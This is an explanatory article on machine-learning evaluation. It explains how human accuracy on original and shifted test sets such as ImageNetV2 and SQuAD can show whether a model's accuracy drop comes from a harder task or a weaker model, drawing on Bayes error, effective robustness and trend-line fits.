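# Using human accuracy to tell whether a model's drop on a shifted test set reflects a harder task or a weaker model

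## Accuracy drops on new test sets and their two explanations

Machine-learning models usually score lower on a new test set than on the one their developers worked with. The new examples may be more ambiguous, so that no model or person could score as high on them as on the old ones. Or they may be no more ambiguous, and the models handle them badly. Measuring how well people do on both test sets is one way to tell which explanation is right.

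The best-known case is ImageNetV2, a second test set for ImageNet that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, sorted into a thousand classes of animals and objects, on which researchers had compared image-recognition models for almost ten years. The group did not set out to make a harder test, and followed the original procedure as closely as they could: they took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and gave crowd workers the original labelling instructions. They then tested models from a decade of research on the new photographs, and every model did worse, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The top model on the original test set fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the much older AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. The group estimated that the drop equalled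 about five years of progress in the field, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

A classifier is a program that takes an input, here a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Developers fit it to a training set of labelled examples, then count its mistakes on a test set of labelled examples held back from training. The test set is a sample from the data distribution, which gives the probability of each pair of input and label. Developers use the count to estimate the classifier's error rate over the whole distribution.

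A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model learned from and the one it is tested on. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with such shifts, including tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data and wildlife photographs from new cameras. Here, the original test set comes from the same source as the training data, and the shifted test set comes from a different source or selection process. ImageNetV2 counts as shifted even though its creators tried to avoid a shift, because repeating a collection procedure does not guarantee the same distribution.

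### Three parts of a drop

Let S be the original test set and D its distribution, and let S′ and D′ be the same things for the shifted test set. Write L for a model's error rate on any of them. The rise in error from the old test set to the new one is then a sum of three differences:

L(S′) − L(S) = [L(D) − L(S)] + [L(D′) − L(D)] + [L(S′) − L(D′)]

This is Recht and colleagues' decomposition with the signs reversed, so that a loss of accuracy is positive. They call the first bracket the adaptivity gap. It is positive if developers have tuned their models to the particular images in S, so that the old score overstates the models' accuracy. The second bracket is the distribution gap, the systematic effect of moving from D to D′. The third is the generalization gap, which is only random variation from sampling S′.

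Sampling error is the easiest explanation to rule out, because an 11-point drop is far too large. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 images, so a 95% confidence interval extends at most about one point either side of the measured accuracy, and a 99.99% interval at most about two.

The more serious explanation was that models had been tuned to the old test set. Developers had used the same images for years to choose between designs, and Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists overfitting to benchmarks among the standing complaints about this practice. If tuning were the cause, later models should have lost part of their gains on the new test set, since they came out of more rounds of tuning. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. Each additional percentage point of accuracy on the original ImageNet test set went with about 1.1 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10,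 a smaller benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes for which they also built a new test set, the figure was about 1.7.

That doesn't rule out every form of overfitting. Perhaps any amount of tuning costs a model a roughly constant number of points, in which case old and new models would lose alike and the pattern would look much as it does. Recht and colleagues concede this. One of their side experiments on CIFAR-10 bears on it, though. They pooled the training images with the original test images, held out a different part of the old training set each time, and retrained. A standard network that scored 93.6% on the original test set scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the five held-out parts, and 84.9% on the new test set. If its original score had owed much to tuning on those particular test images, the held-out parts should have brought it down. (The argument is not airtight, since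 developers had those training images in hand all along.)

Evidence from outside image recognition supports the same conclusion. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built a new Wikipedia test set for SQuAD, a benchmark in which models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Across more than 100 models, the old and new scores differed by 1.5 points on average. Stronger models lost slightly more, since each additional point on the old test set went with about 0.92 points on the new one. XLNet, the top model, lost 2.7 points, while the much weaker AllenNLP BiDAF lost 0.7. But scores on the new test set kept rising in a straight line with scores on the old one, even among the best models, where overfitting should have made them level off. Miller and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of overfitting, so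 years of competition on one test set need not inflate scores by much.

That leaves the distribution gap, which Recht and colleagues treat as their leading hypothesis. It attributes the drop to some difference between the two sets of photographs. They suspect the difference arose when people chose which images to keep, but they don't identify what it is. A discriminator, a network trained to tell old CIFAR-10 test images from new ones, reached at most 53.1% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The difference was subtle, yet it lowered the accuracy of ordinary CIFAR-10 models by about eight points.

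### Bayes error and excess error

The distribution gap can itself be divided into a change in unavoidable error and a change in avoidable error. Some mistakes are unavoidable. If two photographs look exactly alike but one is labelled "husky" and the other "wolf", no predictor that sees only the photographs can get both right. The Bayes error of a distribution is the lowest error rate that any predictor could reach on it, given only the inputs. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026) define it this way in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* and stress that it depends only on the data distribution. For accuracy, the best possible score is one minus the Bayes error. For other measures, such as the word-overlap score F1 used in question answering, it is the highest expected score any predictor could reach. A predictor's excess error is the difference between the best possible score and its own score on the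 same distribution.

Suppose the task is to label photographs as husky or wolf. Nine in ten are clear, and their labels are certain. The other tenth are blurred, and among photographs that look like any one of them, 70% are labelled "husky" and 30% "wolf". The best answer for a blurred photograph is always "husky", which is wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes error is therefore 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%, and the best possible accuracy is 97%. In general, the best predictor picks the most probable label for each input, and the Bayes error is the average, over all inputs, of the probability that this label is wrong. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) interprets it as the average uncertainty of the labels.

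If a new test set contains 40% blurred photographs, the Bayes error becomes 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. A blurred photograph still has a 70% chance of showing a husky, and the labels of clear photographs are still certain. This is a covariate shift, a change in how often each input appears while the label probabilities for any given input stay the same. The usual account of covariate shift, for instance in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026), adds that the optimal classifier remains the same. It does here, since "husky" is still the best answer for every blurred photograph, but it now makes four times as many mistakes. The best possible score can therefore fall even when the best predictor has not changed.

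Bayes error can also rise because the labels themselves become noisier. In the earlier example, where one photograph in ten is blurred, if hurried annotators mislabel 5% of the clear ones at random, the Bayes error rises by 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5 percentage points, from 3% to 7.5%. This is a concept shift, a change in the probabilities of the labels given the input. Defining it this way requires that a label may be uncertain even when the input is known. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) allows for this uncertainty in its theory. Many earlier treatments assumed that each input had exactly one label, which makes the Bayes error always zero and attributes every mistake to the model.

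Since a model's error is the Bayes error plus its excess error, the distribution gap is a sum as well. Writing B for Bayes error and E for excess error:

L(D′) − L(D) = [B(D′) − B(D)] + [E(D′) − E(D)]

If a model scores 92% on the original husky-and-wolf photographs and 80% on the test set with 40% of the photographs blurred, its error rises from 8% to 20%. Nine points of that rise are Bayes error, which goes from 3% to 12%. The other three are excess error, which goes from 5% to 8%.

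*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides a drop differently. Its opening example is a model that predicts whether people have jobs, trained on data from West Virginia, whose accuracy falls from 70% there to 61% in Maryland. The paper splits such a drop into three terms, which cover hard cases from training becoming more common, changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and cases that were rare or missing in training. This split is useful for deciding what to repair, but each term measures the losses of one particular model. A case counts as hard if that model does badly on it, whether or not another model or a person could do better. Any of the three terms may therefore be mostly Bayes error or mostly excess error.

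A better model can reduce only the excess error, not the Bayes error. If most of the 11-point drop on ImageNetV2 were Bayes error, the models would be about as good as everyone had thought, and any remedy would involve sharper photographs or more careful labels. If the drop were mostly excess error, the models would have a weakness that did not show up on the original test set but probably would in use. Ushio and colleagues add that more training or a larger model is unlikely to help when a model is already close to the best possible score.

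### Why model scores cannot settle it

Nobody observes the Bayes error, and a model's error rate only puts an upper limit on it. The two accounts below of the top ImageNet model's drop both start from a hypothetical Bayes error of 5% on the original test set.

| | Original test set | ImageNetV2 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed error | 17.1% | 27.8% | 10.7 |
| Harder task: Bayes error | 5.0% | 15.7% | 10.7 |
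| Harder task: excess error | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0 |
| Weaker model: Bayes error | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 |
| Weaker model: excess error | 12.1% | 22.8% | 10.7 |

Both explanations fit the observed scores perfectly, as does any mixture of them. Testing more models of the same sort doesn't help much, because these models learned from largely the same training photographs and could well share a weakness. A similar drop in every model therefore doesn't show that the task became harder.

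One way around this is to train a model on the new kind of data. Koh and colleagues discuss a task in which models find wheat heads in photographs of fields, with training images from Europe and test images from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and densely packed heads are harder to pick out, so part of any drop might come from harder images rather than unfamiliar fields. They therefore kept the test images fixed and changed the training images. A model trained on the European fields scored 49.6%, and a model trained on data that included some of the North American fields scored 63.3%. The best possible score on the test images must therefore be at least about 63%, so roughly 14 points of the first model's error were excess error.

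That takes many labelled examples from the new source, which are often scarce. Recht and colleagues tried something similar on CIFAR-10, adding about 1,000 of their 2,000 new images to the 50,000 in the training set. Accuracy on the remaining new images rose from 84.9% to 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another. Such a small gain could mean that the best possible accuracy is lower on the new images, but a thousand images may also have been too few to teach the model much.

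Another approach is to estimate the Bayes error directly. The methods of Ushio and colleagues start from soft labels, which give the probability of each possible label for an input instead of a single label. These methods cover tasks with two classes, whereas ImageNet has a thousand. Good soft labels are also expensive, since the obvious way to get them is to ask many annotators about every input and average their answers.

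Testing people is an easier check. They did not learn to see from the benchmark's training set, so there is less reason to expect them to share the models' blind spots, but they should also struggle with truly ambiguous images. Recht and colleagues made a first attempt at this check on CIFAR-10. They took roughly the 5% of images in each test set that the most models got wrong (500 old and 115 new), mixed them together and had nine graduate students label them. Four students did better on the old images and five on the new. On average, the students scored 0.8 points higher on the new images.

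The experiment was small, and its authors called it preliminary. With 115 new images, each student's score is uncertain by seven or more points either way, and results on the hardest 5% of images don't show how people would do on the rest of the test set. The students also got between 15% and 33% of the old images wrong, so the selected images were hard for people too, but the new ones were no harder than the old. A separate study, *Evaluating machine accuracy on ImageNet*, addressed the same question for ImageNet. Two of its human labelers lost less than a point of accuracy on the new photographs, while the models lost 5 to 8 points.

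## What a human score proves about the best possible score

In the ImageNet comparison, people did about as well on the new photographs as on the old ones, while the models did worse. This suggests that the models are at fault, though showing it requires an argument that connects human scores to the best possible score, which may be higher. The argument starts from the fact that a person who looks at a photograph and names its class is a predictor, so on average no person can score higher than the best possible predictor.

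### Limits on how much harder the task became

Let m and m′ be a model's scores on the original and shifted test sets, h and h′ the human scores, and B and B′ the best possible scores. (In the formulas of the previous section, B stood for the Bayes error.) Treat all six as averages over the whole data distributions, and leave sampling error aside for the moment. The model's excess error is B − m on the original test set and B′ − m′ on the shifted one, so its drop is

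m − m′ = (B − B′) + [(B′ − m′) − (B − m)]

The first term is the fall in the best possible score, and the bracket is the growth in the model's excess error. B and B′ are unknown, but h′ can't be larger than B′.

People have scored h′ on the shifted test set, so the best possible score is at least h′. The model's excess error, the gap between its score m′ and the best possible score, is therefore at least h′ − m′. This doesn't yet explain the model's drop, because its excess error may have been just as large on the original test set.

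Explaining the drop takes a limit on B as well, and the only certain one is that no score exceeds 100%. The best possible score can therefore have fallen by at most 1 − h′, from a perfect score to the level that people reached. If the model dropped by more than that, the remainder is the model's own failure:

growth in excess error ≥ (m − m′) − (1 − h′)

A stronger conclusion needs an assumption about people. The human skill assumption is that people are no closer to the best possible score on the shifted test set than on the original one, or B′ − h′ ≥ B − h. Rearranging gives B − B′ ≤ h − h′, which means that the best possible score fell by no more than the human score did. Then

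growth in excess error ≥ (m − m′) − (h − h′)

The right-hand side equals (h′ − m′) − (h − m), which is how much the gap between people and the model widened.

Suppose a model scores 90% on the original test set and 75% on the shifted one, while people score 94% and 92%. The best possible score on the shifted set is then at least 92%, so the model is at least 17 points below it. The best possible score fell by at most 8 points, from 100% to 92%, so growth in excess error accounts for at least 7 points of the model's 15-point drop. Under the human skill assumption, the best possible score fell by at most 2 points, so excess error grew by at least 13.

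If people fall to 84% instead of 92%, the best possible score may have fallen by as much as 16 points, which is more than the model's whole 15-point drop. For example, the best possible score could have gone from 100% to 85%. The model would then be 10 points short of it on both test sets, and no worse than before. Without the assumption, then, we can't tell what caused the drop, and people would have to score above 85% on the shifted test set to show that the model got worse. The model is still at least 9 points below the best possible score on that test set, and with the assumption, its excess error grew by at least 5 points.

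All these figures are minimums. Excess error may have grown by more, since the best possible score could have risen even while people did worse.

Miller and colleagues draw the more cautious of these conclusions about their question-answering models. People scored well above the trend line fitted to the models' scores, so the group ruled out a change in Bayes error as the cause of the entire drop. *Evaluating machine accuracy on ImageNet* goes a little further and says that human robustness proves that classifiers equally accurate on both ImageNet test sets exist. That is literally true, because the people in the experiment are such classifiers. But the best possible score is a maximum over every conceivable rule for labeling inputs, and a good rule can exist even if no known training method would find it.

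Sampling error matters more here than it did for the models because people answer far fewer questions. If the 92% in the example came from 1,000 test items, it is uncertain by about 1.7 points either way, so a cautious estimate of the guaranteed growth in excess error is a little over 5 points instead of 7. With 100 items, the margin is about 5 points, which leaves less than 2 points of guaranteed growth. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reports that human scores for six of the ten language-understanding tasks in SuperGLUE came from only 100 items, in one case 3% of the test set, while the models answered the whole test set.

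### The human skill assumption

In the first version of the example, the assumption raises the guaranteed growth from 7 points to 13. In general it adds 1 − h, the furthest people could have been from the best possible score on the original test set. The argument barely depends on the assumption if people score 99% there, since it adds only one point, but depends on it almost entirely if they score 70%, since it then adds 30.

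The assumption fails when people are more familiar with the shifted data. Suppose the best possible score was 100% on the original test set, where people scored 94%, and 93% on the shifted one, where they scored 92%. People fell 6 points short of the best possible score on the original set and 1 point short on the shifted one. The best possible score fell by 7 points, so the model's excess error grew by only 8 points, not 13. The figure of 7 still holds because it doesn't use the assumption. Something like this could happen if the original questions were about encyclopedia articles on technical subjects and the new ones were about reviews of kitchen goods.

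Nobody can check the assumption directly, because that would require knowing B and B′. How the human participants prepared for the tests provides indirect evidence. Miller and colleagues, who served as their own human subjects, each answered 500 practice questions from the original training set and compared their answers with the key. The ImageNet labelers also trained only on photographs from the original source. If this practice helps, it should bring people closer to the best possible score on the original test set than on the shifted one, which is the direction the assumption requires. But people also have years of everyday experience with reading and looking at things, and it is hard to say on which test set that helps more.

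Without the assumption, equal human scores on two test sets don't show that the best possible scores are equal. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under many kinds of shift and asked what the highest accuracy a model could reach on the shifted test sets was. They chose natural shifts where people had reviewed the images and kept only correctly labelled ones. From this they inferred that an ideal classifier would have no substantial gap between the original and shifted test sets, and they cited the similar human scores on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 as confirmation.

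Correct labels are not quite enough for this inference, because the label on a blurred photograph of a husky can be correct even if nobody could recover it from the photograph. The human scores address this problem, but mainly because they are high. If people had scored 60% on both test sets, the best possible score could have fallen from 100% to 60% without the human scores revealing it. The ImageNet labelers all scored above 90% on the new photographs, which leaves much less room for such a fall.

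### Why a low human score proves nothing

A high human score shows that the best possible score is high, but if the human score is low, the best possible score could still be anywhere from there to 100%. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* that reversible transformations of the inputs don't change the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve. A classifier can reverse the transformation and then apply whichever classifier was best before. For example, if someone shuffled the pixels of every test photograph according to one fixed pattern, people would see noise and drop to guessing, but the best possible score would stay the same.

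The human skill assumption holds in that case, since people end up further from the best possible score than they were before. The bound based on it is still true but useless, because it allows for a large fall in the best possible score when there was none.

The best possible score can be far above the human score. Ophthalmologists can't tell a patient's sex from photographs of the retina above chance level, but neural networks can. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* confirms that networks can do this for patients with diabetic eye disease. It also lists an earlier network, trained on about 1.8 million images, that scored 0.97 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Anyone who took the doctors' score as the limit would wrongly conclude that the photographs contain no information about sex.

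The same mistake is easy to make when comparing two test sets. *FQuAD* (2020) describes a French question-answering benchmark that its creators enlarged with new questions. People's answers matched the key exactly on 78.4% of the original test questions and 74.1% of the new ones, and the paper calls this gap "a proof" that the new questions are more difficult. The gap shows that they were more difficult for people, but not whether the best possible score was any lower.

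A human score is therefore a lower bound on the best possible score, yet researchers often call it a ceiling. *Deriving a Quantitative Relationship Between Resolution and Human Classification Error* (2019) describes the usual practice of taking the lowest error rate that a human expert achieves as a good approximation of the Bayes error. That may be a fair guess for tasks at which people excel, such as recognising faces or cats, but it assumes that nothing can do much better than the expert, which a lower bound doesn't establish.

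In language processing, the supposed ceiling on a model's score is usually the agreement between annotators, which amounts to one person's score when another person's labels are the answer key. Boguslav and Cohen, in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, quoted six papers that treat agreement as an upper bound. Neither they nor a professional search service could find a source that establishes this, and they found 20 systems that had scored above it. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, then showed in a simulation how a model can exceed agreement. Two simulated annotators labelled items with some randomness, and a simple model learned from their labels. The model scored an average F1 of 0.67 against the annotators, who scored 0.58 against each other. The model scored higher because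 it always gave the more likely label, while the annotators sometimes gave the other one.

According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), models passed SQuAD's human F1 score of 91.22 in September 2018 and reached 95.38 in 2020. Once a model beats the human score, the best model's score is the better lower bound on the best possible score, and it can replace h′ in judging how much a weaker model could improve. Human scores are useful here only because people are often the best predictors available on the shifted test set.

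### The same input and no sight of the answers

A person can't beat the best predictor when both work from the same input. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, proves that the best predictor can choose, for each input separately, the answer with the lowest expected loss. The blurred husky-or-wolf photographs are labelled "husky" 70% of the time, so a person labelling one has at most a 70% chance of being right, even if their answer varies from day to day. This limit assumes that the answer and the label are connected only through the photograph.

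General knowledge doesn't break this condition. Someone who has seen thousands of dogs is better at judging which label is likelier for a given photograph, but the best predictor is, by definition, based on the exact probabilities. In the textbook's example, the task is to predict the sex of an abalone, a kind of sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. The best rule is to answer "male" for up to eight rings and "female" for nine or more, and it makes many mistakes because the two sexes have similar numbers of rings. A marine biologist who learns only the number of rings can't improve on that rule, however much they know about snails.

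A biologist who can also measure the shell might beat the best possible score for predicting a snail's sex from its number of rings alone. Shell length varies between snails and may help predict sex even when the number of rings is known. This extra context creates a different task with its own best possible score. In the husky-and-wolf test set with 40% blurred photographs, the best possible accuracy, B′, was 88%. People who could also read the owners' captions might score 100%, and using that score as a lower bound on B′ would put the bound 12 points too high.

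This error is easy to make in medicine, because doctors normally read a scan with the patient's history to hand. *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging* found that clinical information helped residents more than it helped experienced readers. If a network sees only the scan, a fair human score has to come from doctors who see only the scan.

When people see less than the model does, their score is still a valid lower bound on the best possible score, but a weaker one. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models and people the same 960 questions about images, with the people under four viewing conditions. People who saw an image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question got 66.9% right. Those who read the question first and looked without a time limit got 81.0%, and on one benchmark the difference was 24 points. Thirteen of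 the models beat the first group and six beat the second.

The paper describes even the 81% as "not a human ceiling", partly because some details may have been too small to make out on a fixed-size screen. On one question from V*, a benchmark that tests for small details in large images, at most two of five people answered correctly under any viewing condition, while 13 of the 14 models that process image and question together got it right.

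Differences in viewing conditions between the two test sets distort the comparison more. Suppose people in the earlier example scored 94% on the original test set only because they were rushed, and would have scored 98% with the time they had on the shifted one. Under equal conditions, their accuracy would have fallen by 6 points instead of 2, so the guaranteed growth in the model's excess error is 9 points instead of 13. The ImageNet study avoided this problem by shuffling 1,000 old and 1,000 new photographs together before anyone labelled them.

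The people tested must also not know the answers beforehand. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* points out that a model's score close to or above the best possible score may be a sign that the model trained on the test set. A person's score that high may likewise be a sign that they remember the answers. Three of the five ImageNet labelers had already reviewed the test images and their labels. The researchers made these three wait six months without looking at the data, and added two labelers who had never seen the test images.

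A less obvious leak occurs when the person being scored helped make the answer key. Suppose three annotators label ambiguous items by tossing coins, and the key is the majority label. Each annotator matches the key 75% of the time, even though the best possible score from the input alone is 50%, because the other two outvote an annotator only when both disagree with them. In *Automatic construction of rule-based ICD-9-CM coding systems*, three annotators assigned billing codes to medical records, and their majority vote became the key. On the test set, the first annotator scored 84.6 against the key but only 75.8 and 67.3 against the other two annotators. As the paper suggests, a fourth person with no vote would give a fairer human score.

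### From accuracy to F1

The derivation works for any score that can't exceed 100%, as long as people count as predictors. One such score is F1, which question-answering benchmarks such as SQuAD use. *SQuAD* (2016) defines it by comparing the words of an answer with those of a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 counts. The final score is the average over all questions.

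In one of the paper's examples, one person answered "monsoon trough" and another answered "movement of the monsoon trough". If the short answer is scored against the long one, precision is 1 because both its words appear in the long answer. Recall is 0.5 because the long answer has four words, not counting "the", so F1 is 0.67. If half of all annotators would give the short answer and half the long one, and the key contains one of them at random, either answer scores (1 + 0.67)/2 = 0.83 on average, and no other answer does better. The best possible F1 on that question is therefore 83%, even though neither group is wrong. Averaging such figures over all questions gives B, and the three conclusions follow as before.

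F1 has another form for yes-or-no tasks, such as finding the few faulty parts in a large batch. This form is computed from the error rates over the whole test set rather than averaged over items, so the best answer to one item can depend on the others. The conclusions still hold, since a person is still a predictor and 100% is still the maximum. But this F1 depends on how common positive cases are. Under the formula in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a predictor that catches 90% of positives and raises a false alarm on 5% of negatives has an F1 of 92% when half of the items are positive, and 77% when one in ten is. A shifted test set with fewer positives can therefore lower everyone's F1, including that of people who are as good at the task as before.

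People and models have to be scored the same way. SQuAD has at least three reference answers per question. Its creators treated the second as the human answer and scored it against the others, which gave a human F1 of 86.8. A model's answer is scored against all the references, and an extra reference can only raise a score, so Declerck and colleagues think this method probably underrates people. *NewsQA* (2016) reports a human F1 of 90.5 from SQuAD's creators and 80.7 from its own measurement, which used a different method. Question format also matters. When Kang and colleagues switched from two answer options to the benchmarks' original sets of up to five, people's accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI systems.

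Marking people too strictly only weakens the lower bound their score provides, but marking them too leniently can raise their score above the best possible one. The human skill assumption relies on the difference between two human scores, so even strict marking distorts the result if it is stricter on one test set than on the other. A ten-point discrepancy like the one between the two SQuAD figures would be enough to mask most of a 15-point drop, or to produce most of one where none exists.

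## What it means for people to score above the models' trend line

If people lose 3 points on a new test set and models lose 12, the reason may be that people are better at the task, since better predictors often lose less, rather than that models have a weakness people lack. On CIFAR-10, the strongest model that Recht and colleagues tested fell by only 2.9 points, from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much weaker one fell by 12.5, from 85.6% to 73.1%. People who started at 98% and lost 3 points would have done no better than a model of the same quality. It is fairer to compare people with a typical model that matches their accuracy on the original test set. Such a model may not exist, but a trend line through many models' scores gives an estimate of how it would do.

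### Fitting the line

Each model is a point on a graph, with its original score on the horizontal axis and its shifted score on the vertical one. The trend line is the line that passes closest to the points. For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues' line was

new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

in percentage points, and for the two CIFAR-10 test sets it was

new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ResNet-152, for example, scored 78.3% on the original ImageNet test set. The line predicts 66.7% on the new one, and the model scored 67.0%.

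The line fits less well at the ends of the accuracy range. An older method based on Fisher vectors scored 35.1% on the original ImageNet test set and 24.1% on the new one, where the line predicts 18.8%. The best CIFAR-10 model scored 95.5% on its new test set, where the line predicts 93.6%. A straight line this steep can't hold at every accuracy, since the ImageNet line predicts zero on the new test set for a model that scores 18% on the old one.

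Researchers therefore often fit the line on the probit scale, which transforms each accuracy with the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function (Φ⁻¹). An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes 3.1. On this scale, moving from 97.7% to 99.9% is about as large a step as moving from 50% to 84%. The scale is unbounded, so a straight line on it never reaches 0% or 100%.

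Mania and Sra compared the two kinds of fit on 66 of the ImageNet models in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020). The line fit better on the probit scale. R² (the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for) was 0.998, compared with 0.988 on the ordinary scale, and the worst prediction was off by 1 point instead of 4.4.

The uneven drops on CIFAR-10 are also nearly equal on the probit scale. The seven models in Recht and colleagues' summary table lost between 2.9 and 12.5 percentage points, but each lost between 0.42 and 0.47 on the probit scale. The best model lost the fewest points because its accuracy was near the top of the range, where a similar probit shift changes accuracy less.

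Effective robustness is the distance between a predictor's shifted score and the line's prediction. Taori and colleagues introduced it because neither the shifted score nor the drop is enough to rank models. In their example, one model goes from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher shifted score, but it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5. They write β(x) for the shifted score that the line predicts from an original score of x, and define

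effective robustness = shifted score − β(original score)

To find β, they used only the 78 standard models in their collection, which were trained on the usual ImageNet training set without any technique meant to make them more robust. They fitted the line on the logit scale (the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer), which is similar to the probit scale, and converted its predictions back to percentages. A standard model should have an effective robustness near zero. Even models trained on far more data were rarely much above the line. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 classes of images was 2.1 points above it, several trained on a billion Instagram pictures were about 1.5 above, and one trained on 300 million Google images was 0.2 below.

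The same subtraction works for people. In the notation of the previous section, their effective robustness is h′ − β(h).

### The line is not a ceiling

The 2019 trend lines predict that a model with a perfect score on the original test set would score 96.3% on the new CIFAR-10 images and 90.8% on ImageNetV2. If these were the best possible scores on the new test sets, the task would have become 3.7 and 9.2 points harder. The ImageNet line doesn't establish such a limit, because the best model scored 82.9% on the original test set and the 90.8% figure comes from extending the line another 17 points.

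Neither limit applies on the probit scale. As the original score approaches 100%, its probit value grows without bound. For any line with a positive slope, the predicted probit value on the new test set does too, so the predicted score also approaches 100%.

This doesn't show that the best possible score is 100%, because every rising line on that scale ends there. If 10% of the new images were impossible to classify, real scores would have to level off at 90% or below, and a line fitted to models scoring between 24% and 72% might not show this. Both kinds of fit describe how the tested models behave, not the best possible score, and a different kind of predictor may lie above or below the fitted line.

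### Why models fall on a line

Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each example has a difficulty τ, and difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each classifier has a single skill level s and gets an example right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function.

That probability is the chance that a standard normal random number Z is below s − τ, which is the same as the chance that Z + τ is below s. Over the whole test set, Z + τ is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ² + 1. The classifier's accuracy is therefore

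accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

and its accuracy on the probit scale, a, is just (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1). Let 1 stand for the original test set and 2 for the shifted one. Solving the original test set's equation for s and putting the result into the shifted one's gives

a₂ = u × a₁ + v

u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1)

v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

The equation no longer contains the skill s, so all classifiers lie on the same line. Its slope depends on how widely difficulty varies in each test set, and its intercept is negative if the new examples are harder on average. If difficulty varies equally in both, the slope is 1 and every classifier loses the same amount on the probit scale, which is roughly what happened on CIFAR-10.

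Recht and colleagues warn against treating this as the true explanation, though there is some evidence for its main component. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) scored test images by how much they confuse models. It found higher average scores in shifted datasets and identified this as a major source of the drop in accuracy. But because the score comes from models, it can't be used to distinguish ambiguous images from those that only models find confusing.

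In Recht and colleagues' model, no example is truly ambiguous. A classifier with enough skill gets any example right, so the best possible score is 100% on both test sets, and a "harder" example is just one that takes more skill. The model therefore explains the trend line without any change in Bayes error, but it doesn't rule out such a change, because it assumes there is none.

If people differed from the models only in having more skill, they would lie on the line too. People who score above it must differ in some other way. The natural interpretation is that they find different examples hard. For instance, an odd camera angle might cause most networks to fail but hardly trouble a person, while a person might struggle with two similar dog breeds that a network can tell apart.

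Another possibility is that people make careless mistakes. Suppose a person who pays attention would score 99.5% on the original test set and 98.3% on the new one. That is a drop of 0.45 on the probit scale, the same as for the CIFAR-10 models, so this person is exactly on the line. Now suppose they press the wrong key on 5% of the images in each set. Their scores become 94.5% and 93.4%, but a model that scores 94.5% on the original set would get only 87.5% on the new one. The person is now about 6 points above the line, even though the same images are hard for them and for the models. Such slips make it unsafe to conclude that people see the images differently. They don't create a false alarm about the models, whose excess error has still grown in this example.

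### Models that make the same mistakes

Mania and Sra explain the line without assumptions about normal distributions or skill numbers. They start from the observation that a stronger model usually gets right nearly everything a weaker one does. For every pair of their 66 ImageNet models, the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on less than 9% of the images, and for 76% of the pairs this happened on less than 5%.

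Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80%, and each correctly classifies every image the weaker ones do. The middle model gains 10 points over the weakest on one group of images, and the strongest gains another 10 on a different group. If both groups become 20% more common in the new test set, each gain becomes 12 points and the models stay on a straight line. They leave the line only if the shift changes how common the two groups are by very different amounts. In one of Mania and Sra's examples, the new scores are 50%, 90% and 90% because the first group has become four times as common and the second has disappeared.

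The explanation therefore also depends on the two test sets being fairly close. Mania and Sra checked this by taking models three at a time and counting how often each combination of right and wrong answers occurred in the old and new ImageNet test sets. Apart from small constants, these frequencies changed by factors between 0.69 and 1.38. Changes of that size would not guarantee a line if the models made their mistakes independently. Three independent models that scored 60%, 70% and 80% on the old set could score 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6% on the new one, with the middle model 16 points off the line through the other two. If each model gets right everything the weaker ones do, changes of that size leave the middle model within 5.5 points of the line.

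On this account, a predictor above the line either correctly classifies different images than earlier models did or does well on kinds of images that the shift made much more common. Either could be true of people. Because the models' mistakes overlap, testing many models of the same sort adds little evidence about how hard the new images are.

### Above the line on a harder task

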